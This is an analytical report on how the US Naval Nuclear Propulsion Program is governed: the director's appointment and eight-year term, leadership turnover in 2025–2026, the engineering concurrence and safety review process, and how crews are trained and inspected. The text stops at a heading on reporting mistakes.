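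*National Nuclear Security Administration*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the NNSA's federal workforce fell by 236, or 11.9 percent, from 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 to 1,755 by the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. Most of those who left chose to retire or resign, and the agency hired very few people for about a year. Its losses included nuclear engineers and contract specialists. GAO's summary gives no separate figure for Naval Reactors, so the exemption may have kept staffing there steady or only slowed a decline.

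The Navy half of the Program is harder to judge. The Defense Department cut more than 78,000 civilian jobs in 2025, about 10 percent of the total, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. In February 2026 Navy Secretary John Phelan told Navy leaders to study staff reductions of 10 to 20 percent in certain areas. These included the Secretary's own offices and the commands that submit budgets, according to *Navy Begins Enterprise Review of Civilian Workforce Structure* (Smith, 2026). One of those commands is the Naval Sea Systems Command, which includes the Navy side of Naval Reactors. Neither account mentions Naval Reactors, so it may have been exempt.

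The Defense Department's experience shows the risk of relying on statutes. GAO explains that the law bars the Secretary of Defense from reducing planned civilian staffing without first analyzing the effects on matters such as readiness and workload. Some parts of the department did not consistently do this analysis. Many of the 2025 staff losses also came from resignations and unfilled jobs, which fall outside the yearly planning process that the law covers, so officials could shrink the workforce a great deal without having to do the analysis.

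Executive Order 12344 has a similar gap. The director can use their say over appointments to reject a bad candidate, but not to hire a good one during a hiring freeze. The order also doesn't specify who may dismiss staff. In February 2025, an exemption, not the statute, kept Naval Reactors' engineers out of the resignation program, and the administration could have refused to grant it.

The administration has also revived a plan to move civil servants who influence policy into a category with weaker protection against dismissal. Engineers at Naval Reactors write binding safety standards, so a personnel office could argue that some of them belong in that category. No public source appears to show whether the administration has moved any of them. An engineer who is easy to dismiss may be slower to tell a superior that a reactor should stay shut down.

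## How directors are appointed, how long they serve and who can remove them

The director is harder to dismiss than the engineers. Executive Order 12344, which only Congress can now change, sets an eight-year term that neither the Secretary of Energy nor the Secretary of the Navy can end alone.

### The rules in the order

Sections 2 to 4 of the text at the Reagan Library set out the rules. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and can be a civilian or an active or retired Navy officer. The Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy each appoint the same person for their own department. Both need the president's approval, which the Navy Secretary seeks through the Secretary of Defense. The term is eight years, but the two Secretaries can agree to end it early or extend it. If the director is a Navy officer, the president nominates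 them for admiral, the Navy's highest peacetime rank.

Hardly anyone in the United States has worked on naval reactors outside the Program, so the experience requirement means in practice that the director comes from inside it. All seven directors since Rickover had been submarine officers. The Navy Secretary's job has no such requirement. John Phelan, whom the Senate confirmed as Secretary in March 2025 (Shane, *Senate confirms Phelan as next Navy Secretary*, 2025), was an investor who had never served in the military.

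But no independent body checks whether a candidate for director qualifies. A president and two Secretaries who wanted a compliant director could probably find one among the many former submarine officers with nuclear training.

The order doesn't give the Senate a vote on the director, but the Senate confirms every admiral, so in practice it has voted on each new director. In May 2023, President Biden nominated William Houston to succeed Admiral James Caldwell, whose eight years ended that August. Caldwell stayed in office until Houston took over in January 2024, probably because Senator Tommy Tuberville was holding up hundreds of military promotions to protest the Pentagon's abortion policy. A civilian director might not need a Senate vote, but no civilian has held the post.

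### Two keys and one president

The Secretaries of the Navy and Energy must both agree to remove a director early. A Navy Secretary angry that the director has kept a submarine in port has to persuade the Energy Secretary, who gains nothing from getting that submarine to sea sooner.

Both Secretaries are political appointees, though, and the president can dismiss either of them at any time. The order lists no grounds for ending a term, so the Secretaries can agree to end one without accusing the director of anything. A president who wanted a new director could tell both Secretaries to end the director's term and replace whichever one refused. The rule protects the director mainly because this would take time and attract attention.

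Stronger legal wording against removal might not protect a director much. By law, a president can remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving any of these reasons.

As commander in chief, the president can also order an admiral serving as director to another post. It's unclear whether such an order would override the eight-year term that Congress has kept in force. An admiral who thought the order unlawful would have to defy the president to test it, and most would probably retire instead.

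Even then, the Navy could not easily fill the job by itself, because the same person has to head both offices and the Energy Secretary would also have to appoint the Navy's choice. A civilian director would be outside the military chain of command and safer from this kind of order, but would lack the rank that lets a military director argue with fleet commanders as an equal.

### Eight directors since 1948

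| Director | Took over | Left | Years in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyman G. Rickover | 4 August 1948 | 31 January 1982 | 33.5 |
| Kinnaird R. McKee | 1 February 1982 | 22 October 1988 | 6.7 |
| Bruce DeMars | 22 October 1988 | 27 September 1996 | 7.9 |
| Frank L. Bowman | 27 September 1996 | 5 November 2004 | 8.1 |
| Kirkland H. Donald | 5 November 2004 | 2 November 2012 | 8.0 |
| John M. Richardson | 2 November 2012 | 14 August 2015 | 2.8 |
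| James F. Caldwell Jr. | 14 August 2015 | 10 January 2024 | 8.4 |
| William J. Houston | 10 January 2024 | In post | Term runs to January 2032 |

Since August 1948 Naval Reactors has had eight directors, while the country has had 14 presidents and 30 confirmed Navy Secretaries. Much of that difference comes from Rickover's long tenure. Since he left there have been seven directors and seven presidents, so directors have changed about as often as presidents. Over the same period there have been 14 confirmed Navy Secretaries, who served about three years on average. Since the NNSA opened in 2000, it has had seven confirmed administrators and Naval Reactors has had five directors.

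DeMars, Bowman, Donald and Caldwell each served about eight years, under presidents of both parties. Houston took over under Biden and stayed on under Trump. A new president therefore usually inherits a director chosen by a predecessor, and that director, unlike the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy, is not expected to resign on inauguration day.

### What eight years changes

A director who puts off maintenance in the second year of the term will probably still be in charge when the equipment fails in the sixth, and will have to explain the failure to the same congressional committees. A Navy officer in an ordinary post has often moved on before something breaks, and a director with a short term could likewise save money and leave the consequences to a successor.

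Long terms also make it hard for people below the director to wait for a change. A contractor or shipyard manager who dislikes a requirement can often stall until a new commander arrives with other priorities, but under Caldwell that would have taken more than eight years, during which the Navy had four confirmed Secretaries.

Even eight years is short compared with the life of a reactor design. In 2012 Donald was already asking the Senate to fund the reactor for the next ballistic-missile submarine, and the Navy is still building that submarine under Houston. Four directors have been responsible for it. Headquarters engineers who stay longer than any director have to remember why their predecessors made each choice.

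A long term also prolongs the harm from a bad appointment. If a director turns out to be timid, or stubborn about a mistaken idea, the Program is stuck with that person until both Secretaries agree to act. It was stuck with Rickover for much longer, because he had no fixed term. After he reached the Navy's retirement age in the 1960s, the government kept him on active duty by renewing his appointment every two years.

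### What Rickover's long tenure cost

In the 1950s Rickover let two kinds of reactor compete at sea before he chose one. He was less patient with later competition from outside his office. In the late 1960s, Navy ship designers were studying alternatives for the next attack submarine under the name CONFORM. Rickover wanted a faster submarine with a larger reactor plant from his own office, and he won. The resulting Los Angeles class was very fast, but its designers gave up some diving depth to save weight.

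Rickover also fought for nuclear surface ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, Chief of Naval Operations from 1970 to 1974, wanted more of the cheaper oil-burning ships. Rickover's allies in Congress responded in 1974 with a law that made nuclear power the norm for major warships unless the president objected. Rickover may have been right about some of these ships, but when one official has that much influence over what a navy builds for two decades, the navy has few chances to discover his mistakes.

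His treatment of people was also a problem. He shouted at subordinates and humiliated officers who wanted to join the Program. A safe organization needs people to report bad news, and most people would rather not take bad news to a bully. The weekly reports from his own representatives partly made up for this, because he didn't have to rely on frightened managers to learn about problems. The bullying probably wasn't what made the Program safe, and it may have made the reports more important.

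In 1985, three years after Rickover retired, a Navy inquiry found that General Dynamics, the owner of the submarine builder Electric Boat, had given him more than $67,000 worth of gifts over 16 years, including jewelry. Navy Secretary John Lehman censured him. Rickover said the gifts had never influenced him, which is believable, since he had publicly accused the company of inflating its bills. But his office was judging the quality of the company's work during those years, and a junior inspector who accepted far less would probably have lost the job. Nobody in either department seems to have been in a position to stop him.

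Lehman had also ended Rickover's career. When Lehman became Navy Secretary in 1981, Rickover was 81, and Lehman thought he held too much power over the Navy. That July, Rickover was directing a test during the sea trials of the submarine *La Jolla* when the crew lost control of its depth for a time. Investigators put much of the blame on him. Lehman persuaded Reagan not to renew the appointment. At a White House meeting in January 1982, by Lehman's account, Rickover shouted at him in front of the president.

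The administration could end Rickover's 33 years of control simply by letting his two-year appointment run out, because the Joint Committee that had once protected him no longer existed. The new eight-year term gave his successors more formal security than he had, but it also set a date for them to leave. The order does not limit extensions, however, so the two Secretaries could still agree to keep a director for decades.

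### Richardson's early departure

John Richardson is the only director who has left to run the Navy. Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced him as the choice for Chief of Naval Operations in May 2015, two and a half years into Richardson's term as director. Defense One's *Obama Nominates Nuclear Chief To Head Navy* (2015) noted that he would be the first head of the nuclear Navy to hold that post. Defense News' *Pentagon Names Next Director of Naval Nuclear Reactors* (2015) reported that no director had left before the end of a full term since McKee retired in 1988.

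Under the order, Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz had to agree to end the term. ExchangeMonitor's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Director Named Chief of Naval Ops* (2015) quotes Carter joking about this at the announcement: "I had to wrestle him away from the secretary of energy." If Moniz had refused, Carter would have had to take the matter to President Obama.

The news site Breaking Defense quoted a congressional staffer who thought Richardson would make an excellent chief but was uneasy about the precedent his selection would set. The site explained that Rickover had wanted an eight-year term to insulate the director's job from pressure by Congress and the Navy.

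The staffer had reason to be uneasy. The directorship had been the last post in a Navy career for Richardson's predecessors, so they could refuse the Navy's leaders without hurting their own prospects. A director who could still rise to the top of the Navy might be a little slower to refuse the people who decide on the promotion. Nobody has shown that Richardson behaved this way, and his public warnings about budget cuts in 2014 risked displeasing some people in Washington.

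The Senate confirmed Richardson as Chief of Naval Operations and Caldwell as his successor at the Program on the same day, 5 August 2015 (Fabrizio, *Richardson Confirmed as Next CNO*, 2015). Caldwell took over nine days later in a small ceremony at headquarters (Dougan, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program Change of Command*, 2015). He served his full term, so Richardson's early departure is still the exception. Richardson's move also meant that for four years the director reported to a Chief of Naval Operations who understood the Program from having run it.

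### The Navy's leadership turnover in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has removed senior officers far more freely than its recent predecessors. By the end of September 2026, the president and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had fired or pushed into retirement more than two dozen military leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026). These removals affected nearly every post around the director.

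| Post | Start of January 2025 | Latest known holder in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of the Navy | Carlos Del Toro | Hung Cao (acting) |
| Chief of Naval Operations | Lisa Franchetti | Daryl Caudle |
| Head of Naval Sea Systems Command | James Downey | Pete Small (acting) |
| NNSA administrator | Jill Hruby | Brandon Williams |
| Director of the Program | William Houston | William Houston |

Some of these changes were routine. Del Toro and Hruby left with the Biden administration. Downey retired after 40 years in the Navy, and Small relieved him on 6 August 2026, according to Jamison's *Pete Small Named Acting NAVSEA Commander After Downey Retirement* (2026).

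By contrast, the administration fired Franchetti, the Chief of Naval Operations, in February 2025, and the Navy had no confirmed chief until the Senate approved Caudle that summer (Ceder 2025, *Senate confirms new top Navy leader, vice chief for Space Force*). By law, the chief serves at the president's pleasure, so removing her did not require a second department's agreement.

Phelan lasted 13 months as Navy Secretary. A source told Reuters on 22 April 2026 that he had been fired (Japan Today, *U.S. Navy Secretary Phelan fired by Pentagon, source says*, 2026), while the Pentagon said only that he was leaving immediately. His deputy, Cao, became acting Secretary, and in September Trump announced that he would nominate Cao as Secretary (Ceder, *Trump to nominate Hung Cao as Navy secretary*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved Cao on 1 December but left him out of a bill to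 confirm more than 100 nominees together (Defense Daily, *Navy Nominations Clear Committee, Top Two Excluded From En Bloc Vote*). So for more than seven months, the Navy's say over the director's job had belonged to an acting official whom the president could replace at any time.

Los Angeles Times' *Trump's pick for Navy secretary is likely to face Iran war questions* (2026) reports that Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, expected the nominee, Cao, to say at his hearing whether he would protect military leaders from partisan interference in their careers. Removing a director early requires the agreement of both the Navy Secretary and the Energy Secretary, so the Energy Secretary's agreement matters more when the Navy Secretary won't resist partisan pressure.

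As far as outsiders can tell, Houston kept his job through all of this. On 5 August 2026, the day before Downey's ceremony, he visited Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine as director and congratulated the team that had just refueled the submarine *Hampton*, according to *Adm. Houston Visits PNSY, Recognizes Team Excellence*, published by DVIDS, the military's news service.

No announcement of a successor appears to have followed, but that is weaker evidence than it used to be that the director hasn't changed. That autumn the Navy fired the top three leaders of the nuclear submarine *South Dakota* after it hit something on the seabed, and two lawmakers complained that nobody had told Congress. *Navy has quietly fired some commanders and other officials, drawing congressional pushback*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, describes other removals that the Navy kept quiet. Hiding a change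 of director would be harder, because the Energy Department would have to appoint the successor and the Senate would have to vote on an officer's promotion to admiral.

Houston still being in the job is only modest evidence that requiring the Energy Secretary's agreement protects a director from removal. There is no public sign that Trump or Hegseth wanted him gone. Hegseth didn't explain the earliest firings, but most were tied to a belief that the officers supported diversity programs, according to the Los Angeles Times, and a director of reactors rarely has reason to discuss those programs. The requirement may have discouraged an attempt to remove Houston, or nobody may have considered one.

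Hegseth has now ordered the services to cut 20 percent of their generals and admirals by 1 January 2027, double his earlier target. He can't abolish the director's post, but Executive Order 12344 allows a civilian to hold it, so the Pentagon could cut an admiral's position by proposing a civilian director. Unless Houston resigned, the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy would first have to agree to end his term. If they then chose another officer, the nomination for admiral would go to a Senate that Democrats will control from January.

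## How engineering decisions are reviewed and approved

Before headquarters approves a change to a reactor plant, engineers from every technical section the change affects must agree to it in writing, which the Program calls concurrence. The director also gets a copy of the proposed reply before anyone sends it, because a director cannot take responsibility for the engineers' decisions without knowing about them.

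The fullest public account of this process comes from NASA (2003), whose safety staff began comparing their methods with the submarine force's in 2002. They learned about Naval Reactors mostly from its own officials, and its head of reactor safety, Storm Kauffman, helped check what they wrote. Their account is therefore good evidence of how Naval Reactors intends to make decisions, but weaker evidence of how it makes them in practice.

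### One valve, step by step

Suppose a valve in a submarine's primary system is wearing out early, and an engineer at Knolls wants to make one of its parts from a different alloy. The engineer has to make the case in a letter, and the laboratory's specialists in related fields review it. A major change, or one that could affect safety, generally also goes to an independent safety committee at the laboratory. The committee can comment but can't approve or reject anything. If the engineers won't accept a comment, the laboratory's general manager decides.

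Nobody at the Knolls laboratory is supposed to ask headquarters whether it would agree with a proposal before the laboratory sends its recommendation letter. NASA explained that this keeps the laboratory responsible for its own assessment. If a metallurgist at Knolls thinks a proposed alloy will crack, the letter has to include that objection and explain why the laboratory didn't follow it. If the objection concerns reactor safety, the general manager has to be told too. The letter then goes to headquarters and to engineers at Bettis, the other laboratory, who are interested in the subject, so people with no stake in the proposal can also read the objection.

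At headquarters, the engineer responsible for the valve asks other sections for comments, often goes back to Knolls with questions, and then writes a reply that approves the change, approves it with comments or refuses it. The staff call the first version of this reply the "tissue", and it should be the engineer's best work, not a rough draft for others to fix.

The engineer decides who has to concur and who only receives a copy. For the valve, specialists in fluid systems, materials and reactor safety would probably have to concur, along with the submarine's project officer. Anyone who only receives a copy can ask to concur too, or name someone the engineer forgot.

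Each concurring engineer has to be satisfied with both the effect on their own specialty and the action as a whole. A materials specialist who likes the alloy but sees that the crew couldn't repair the new part at sea shouldn't sign. If the change affects how sailors run the plant, fleet operators on shore duty at headquarters review it too, and a crew may try it under controlled conditions first.

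Meanwhile, the director receives a pink copy of the draft letter. If the director questions it, the letter can't go out until the author, usually with the section head, settles the matter. Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman, then the director, told the House Science Committee after the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 that Rickover had started this practice in July 1949 (*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*).

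Engineers or their section heads settle most disagreements. If they can't, whoever disagrees writes a dissent, and the director hears both sides and either decides or asks for more evaluation. If the reply has changed substantially by then, the author must check again with the people who had already agreed to it. Headquarters also expects Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory to object if the final answer is technically wrong.

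Putting arguments in writing takes time, but Rickover, as quoted by NASA, said that "nothing so sharpens the thought process as writing down one's arguments." A reviewer could still sign a pile of other people's letters without much thought. But the signatures stay on file, and many engineers spend their whole careers at Naval Reactors, so reviewers may have to deal with a part they approved when it fails.

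Some details have probably changed since 2003. Headquarters did all its official business by letter then, and nobody could authorize an action by e-mail, but it may now circulate the tissue electronically. The numbers of staff and section heads may also have changed. The basic procedure has probably survived, because by 2003 it had already lasted through three changes of director. The valve and reactor safety sections date from 1982 or earlier, since both appear in a list of headquarters sections from that year that Duncan printed.

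### Specifications and safety margins

The headquarters engineer judges the new alloy against the Program's technical specifications, a large set of mostly classified documents covering every part of reactor design, construction, operation and maintenance. Naval Reactors has no separate manual of safety rules. When a part fails in service, engineers can put the lesson into the specification for that part, and the next designer has to follow it. By 2003 the specifications drew on more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation.

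Naval Reactors encourages engineers to write "Why?" documents, which record the reasons for a technical decision. Otherwise, someone might drop an odd-looking requirement without knowing what failure it was meant to prevent. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints a 1979 article in which Rickover called it invaluable to be able to look up the basis for an action years later.

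Naval Reactors tries to set requirements that designers can meet, and rarely lets anyone depart from them. The shuttle program set more ambitious requirements, expected to miss some, and had its manager sign a waiver for each one it missed. In principle, each waiver made people examine the remaining risk, but signing them can become routine for a manager who signs many.

Beckett, the deputy director, said at the safety board's 2003 hearing that headquarters usually refused to consider waivers. If a waiver seemed justified, the requirement was often too narrow, and headquarters would broaden it. This keeps the rules consistent with what headquarters accepts in practice, but it also carries a risk because a broader requirement could apply to every ship that uses the part.

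Even a bad decision about the valve should not damage the reactor. The designers give the plant several layers of protection, an approach called defense in depth, so that an accident would take several failures at once. The reactor regulates itself, runs well inside its limits and has spare components. When something goes wrong, conditions should change slowly enough for the operators to act and correct each other's mistakes. A spare pump does not justify delaying repairs to a broken one, because the designers assumed the ship would have both.

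Different groups must show in separate analyses that the reactor and the public would stay protected. They estimate how likely some failures are, but they mainly assume that a failure has happened and calculate whether the plant would survive it. NASA reported that the staff called this attitude of expecting the worst to happen "Bowman's Axiom".

The designers also limit alarms to those that need a response from an operator. A crew used to ignoring alarms could easily miss an important one. At Three Mile Island, the civilian plant in Pennsylvania whose core partly melted in 1979, more than 50 alarms were already on before the accident, and about 100 more came on when it began.

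This caution puts the new alloy at a disadvantage. Rickover's design principles, which Duncan reprinted, allow only materials that experience has proven for the intended use. Suppliers must also put critical parts through accelerated tests that simulate years of wear. Knolls would have to show that the new alloy has a clear benefit, because headquarters prefers to keep designs that work.

### Two laboratories and a fixed fee

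Headquarters engineers don't normally recheck every calculation from a laboratory in depth. When they want an in-depth check, they can ask the other laboratory to do it. For a new reactor, headquarters chooses one laboratory to lead the design and has the other review it. The reviewing laboratory also leads the design of some components.

In 2003 a subsidiary of Bechtel ran Bettis and a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin ran Knolls, so when one laboratory reviewed the other's designs, the reviewers and designers worked for different companies. One contractor now runs both laboratories. Engineers at Bettis can still find mistakes in Knolls's work, but the review may be weaker because the laboratories are no longer run by companies with separate reputations to protect.

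In 2003 the companies running the laboratories had cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. The government repaid their costs and added a fee agreed in advance, with no bonus for finishing early or spending less, so a laboratory manager could delay a valve for another month of tests without losing the company a bonus. Beckett said the company's financial interest was in doing good work for years so that the government would renew the contract. Suppliers of key components typically had fixed-price contracts, and he acknowledged that shipbuilding contracts did reward lower cost and faster work. Shipyards could therefore still face the cost and schedule pressure that headquarters had removed from the laboratories.

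One drawback of fixed fees is that the contractor earns nothing extra by saving money. A company that depends on one customer for renewal may also be reluctant to disagree with it, so it is more important that the laboratories give their recommendations before they know what headquarters thinks. The terms may have changed since the government brought in a single contractor.

### Getting disagreement to the director

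In 2003 about 25 section heads reported directly to the director, usually with no more than two levels of engineers below them. Some handled a type of equipment, such as valves, and others handled a subject, such as materials, or a group of ships. NASA counted about 40 people reporting to the director, including the heads of field offices and contractors, while Bowman put the number at about 50. Few managers could supervise that many people closely, but these people needed less supervision than most. By Bowman's account, the section heads averaged more than 25 years in the Program. The average was 20 when Rickover left.

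The heads of the laboratories and field offices spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks and sent written reports. Many managers one level below the laboratory heads wrote to the director every four weeks. Anyone who wrote to the director also had to discuss the subject with the headquarters engineers concerned, so those engineers heard about complaints too. Kauffman told the safety board that everyone at headquarters wore civilian clothes. This made it easier for an ensign who was an expert on materials to argue with a captain who wasn't.

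The Program also uses the Challenger disaster to teach its staff about dissent. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch in January 1986 because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. Engineers at the company that made the rocket had argued against launching in such cold weather, but their managers had overruled them.

In 1996 Knolls began giving a three-hour seminar on the Challenger accident, based partly on Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. A materials engineer explains how the seal failed and describes the events that led to the launch, and then the audience discusses the lessons. One is that managers have to seek out minority opinions instead of waiting to hear them. By May 2003 the laboratory had given the seminar 143 times to more than 5,000 people. That month, three months after the loss of Columbia, the audience included 15 senior NASA managers.

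These attendance figures don't prove that people speak up. Bowman told Congress that nobody feared reprisal for disagreeing and that he gave a minority opinion the same weight as the consensus. NASA reported that he was uncomfortable making an important decision if he heard no disagreement. But there seem to be no public figures on how many dissents reach the director or how often the director sides with them. Whether people speak up probably depends a lot on the director's manner. According to Duncan, a good technical argument could persuade Rickover, but Dante's line telling those who enter to abandon all hope appeared above his office door.

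### A safety section without a veto

One section head is in charge of reactor safety and analysis. This person has no equipment to deliver, so they have less reason than the others to trade safety against cost. The section calculates the effects of possible accidents, keeps up with the rules for civilian reactors and keeps track of past problems. Its engineers would review the change to the valve alongside everyone else, but they have no special veto. If they and the valve section could not agree, the director would decide.

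Bowman defended this arrangement by saying that safety should be "mainstreamed", meaning that it should be part of everyone's job rather than imposed by a separate department. In an earlier Navy post, he had told a gathering of equal-opportunity staff that he planned to put them out of their jobs. He meant that a good organization wouldn't need specialists to remind managers to do what's right.

The Navy follows something like the usual advice to keep safety separate from the people who have to meet the schedule, but only for the parts of a submarine outside the reactor plant. There, the program manager building or overhauling the ship must agree on technical matters with a representative of the Navy's chief engineer, who works in another office. A valve in the hull can therefore follow different rules from a valve in the reactor plant of the same submarine.

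The space shuttle program, which lost two crews, supports the case for separation. NASA observed that the program was organized more like Naval Reactors than like the rest of the submarine force, because it settled technical disputes mostly within its own chain of command. The directors of safety and engineering could argue with the shuttle's program manager and appeal to other officials, but they had no veto. Rickover also wrote, in the 1979 article that Yang reprinted, that an independent source should check his work because even the most dedicated people make mistakes.

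Supporters of Bowman's approach worry that engineers will be less careful if they think a safety department will catch their errors. The general manager of Knolls warned his staff that outside reviews did not reduce their own responsibility. Outside reviewers may also know too little about the current work, and the more independent they are, the less they tend to know. NASA called this the "independence dilemma." Each additional veto also takes some authority away from the manager, who then becomes less accountable for the result.

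Every engineer answers for the safety of their own work, such as the design of a valve, while the director still answers for everything. Rickover held that people can share a responsibility without reducing anyone's portion of it. He hated shared responsibility that left each person less accountable, and wrote that it meant nobody was responsible.

The Program is more open to independent checks than Bowman's speech suggests. He said he kept the safety section partly to verify that the engineers weren't "normalizing" threats, or getting used to them. The laboratories have safety committees, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new designs. During tests of a new reactor plant, representatives of the shipyard, the local Naval Reactors office, the crew and the laboratory must agree unanimously on local decisions, and any of them can stop an operation that looks unsafe.

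A safety section without a veto probably works at Naval Reactors because of conditions that the shuttle program lacked. The director must have a technical background and usually stays for eight years. Engineers first work out which solutions are technically acceptable, and only then look for one that fits the budget and schedule. If none fits, Bowman said, they ask for more time or money. According to Duncan, Rickover also called schedules and budgets "political" and wanted technical advice kept free of them. Reactor operators also have more time to respond than shuttle crews did. Without these conditions, a manager under pressure could easily overrule a safety section that had no veto.

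### What the process costs

The most obvious drawback is delay, since even a minor change can need many signatures and a late objection can send it through review again. When asked at the 2003 hearing why this didn't create a huge bottleneck, Kauffman replied that some questions could wait and headquarters worked fast on the urgent ones. Earlier that year, his staff had spent about 36 hours evaluating a problem with an electrical circuit, then restricted how crews could operate their plants until a permanent repair was ready. When time is short, headquarters sometimes imposes cautious restrictions and relaxes them later. This is reasonable, but crews have to work under the restrictions in the meantime.

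The process is also expensive. In 2003 the Program was the only customer of both laboratories. It also relied on 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which made a significant part of their products for the nuclear fleet. A company selling reactors for profit would struggle to pay for so much checking.

Too much caution can stop a reactor from being useful. The first prototype in Idaho had so many automatic safety devices that it kept shutting itself down, Beckett told the safety board, and Rickover had some of them disabled. He made that trade-off himself, and a less knowledgeable director might have disabled the wrong devices.

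Critics in the Navy and the Defense Department accused Rickover's office of blocking smaller, lighter and cheaper reactors. Duncan replied that the office had studied the alternatives seriously. A gas-cooled reactor needed fuel of impossibly high quality, he wrote, and one that used an organic liquid produced a tar that fouled the plant. The liquid metal in the *Seawolf*'s first reactor was corrosive and became highly radioactive. He also pointed out that civilian power companies around the world had chosen pressurized-water reactors.

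Duncan's technical objections are plausible, but the civilian companies' choice of pressurized water is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Program's own Shippingport station had helped make it the standard. His book was also an authorized history, and the office that judged the alternatives had the most invested in the existing design. Duncan accepted that the Navy could build smaller and cheaper nuclear ships if it gave up some shielding, living space and spare parts. Refusing to give these up may have been right, but concurrence inside Naval Reactors would be unlikely to reverse a preference nearly everyone there shared.

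The process also depends heavily on the director, who can stop any letter and settles every dispute that reaches the top. Rickover wasn't certain that his principles would work under another leader, according to Duncan, though nearly all his senior staff were still there two years after he left. Experienced section heads can make up for some of a weak director's faults, but they can't overrule the director. After its visits, NASA suggested giving its own engineers a technical "court of appeal" that would hear opinions they couldn't yet fully support with data, whereas at Naval Reactors dissents go no further than the director.

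## How crews are chosen, trained and inspected, and how mistakes are reported

Sailors in their twenties run the reactor at sea with none of its designers aboard, so a careful design review achieves little unless the crew is careful too. The Program picks its own operators, keeps testing them for as long as they serve, and expects them to report even trivial mistakes. This seems to work well against ordinary errors, but it worked badly when sailors hid what they were doing, as some did for months on the submarine *Hampton* and for at least seven years at a training site in Charleston, South Carolina.

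### Choosing the operators

At least two senior headquarters engineers interview every officer who applies to operate reactors. The director then interviews the applicant and makes the final decision, according to NASA. In the 1950s the chief of naval personnel still made that decision. Most applicants have degrees in engineering, science or mathematics. They come from the Naval Academy, from officer training at civilian universities, or from a program that recruits students specifically for nuclear service.

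Yang points out that Rickover interviewed every officer until the end of his career, even when the Program had thousands of people. He was notorious for seating candidates in a chair with shortened front legs. A brief talk with an admiral probably reveals less about an applicant's ability than the engineers' questions do. But a director who personally accepts every officer can't blame the personnel office for a bad choice.

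Enlisted sailors do most of the hands-on work, and the director doesn't interview them. They are high school graduates who have done well on aptitude tests, and the Navy recruits them directly into the Program. They sign up for four years and agree to a two-year extension because the training is long.

Engineers who want to work at headquarters interview with three senior staff members and then the director. Those hired commit to five years and spend six months at a reactor engineering school at Bettis. After five years, headquarters offers the best a permanent career as naval officers or civil servants.

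### From the classroom to the ship

Enlisted recruits first learn a trade as mechanics, electricians or electronics technicians. They then spend six months in classrooms at the Nuclear Power School, near Charleston, followed by six months learning to operate a working reactor. Officers take the same two courses without the trade school. Some of the training reactors are on land in New York State, and others are aboard retired submarines moored at Charleston. Rickover's staff drew up the basic plan, theory first and then a real reactor, in 1954.

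The American Council on Education recommends that colleges grant 60 to 80 semester hours of credit for the full enlisted curriculum, at least half of a typical bachelor's degree. By 2003 the Program had qualified more than 107,000 sailors.

Students make mistakes on these reactors, so the Program limits reactor power during training, which leaves less heat to remove if something goes wrong. GAO (1991) described a student who was supposed to clean some fuses but pulled out the wrong ones. The reactor lost power and shut itself down, and the student got more training.

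The senior contractor employee on each shift at a training reactor had to prepare for at least five years. A recruit with a technical degree spent six months at the Nuclear Power School, six months at an operating reactor, 15 weeks on plant engineering, and more than three and a half years qualifying on one particular plant. At the time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required a shift supervisor at a civilian power station to have a high school diploma and four years of experience and training.

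Graduates must qualify again aboard their first ship, where the plant may differ from the one they trained on. Training then continues for as long as they operate reactors. Most ships give all their nuclear operators a written examination at least once a month and also hold seminars and emergency drills. Every two years each operator must requalify with another written examination and sometimes an oral one. The captain, the second-in-command and the chief engineer are exempt, but they supervise the training and teach many of the sessions.

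The Navy assigns a crew to a new ship years before its reactor first runs. A team from headquarters examines the crew's knowledge. The director personally gives permission to start the first chain reaction and supervises the first tests at sea.

### Who inspects the crews

A Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board of four to seven people visits each ship once a year. One or two are senior officers who have commanded ships. Over two or three days the board gives the whole engineering department a written examination, reads its records, interviews some of the crew and watches them deal with simulated emergencies. It tells the captain what it found, then reports to the ship's superiors in the fleet and to Naval Reactors.

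The board apparently can't itself order a ship to stop operating, but it reports to people who can. Because two organizations get the results, a fleet commander who wanted to overlook a bad examination would have to explain that to the director, who sets the standards the board uses.

Field office staff watch the laboratories, shipyards and training sites every day. In 2003 there were about 240 of them, including about 70 at each of the two main laboratories and between six and 20 at each shipyard. Inspectors often arrive unannounced, on any of the three daily shifts, and can stop unsafe work immediately. For lesser problems they write up a deficiency, and the manager has a week to say what will be done about it. At Knolls around 1990, field staff observed two training reactors each week for three hours at a time, and once a quarter for 36 hours without a break.

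The heads of these offices usually come from headquarters and often return there to take senior jobs. This helps them understand what headquarters wants, and it gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the director rather than the local managers.

About 20 senior people from headquarters also evaluate each shipyard and training site every two years, and the director presents the findings. Before each evaluation, the site must write an honest assessment of its own weaknesses. The evaluators criticize a site for problems it missed, so managers have a good reason to admit the ones they know about. A manager might still hide a problem that seems unlikely to be discovered, and the Charleston exams turned out to be that kind of problem.

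### The captains' letters

The captain of a nuclear ship writes to the director every quarter while the ship is operating and every month while it is in for maintenance. The quarterly letter must describe the crew's training in detail. A captain's ordinary reports go up through the fleet, where several officers could soften bad news before it reached the director. These letters go directly to the director, who can compare them with reports from the examining board and the field offices.

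In the 1979 article that Yang reprinted, Rickover said he told people to use such reports to describe in plain English the problems they had found, the action they were taking and the help they needed from him. He thought that managers built "management information systems" because they weren't willing to do the tedious work of finding out for themselves.

These letters have an obvious weakness because captains are judging their own ships and the director can affect their careers. Captains also can't report what their crews have kept from them.

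### Reporting small mistakes

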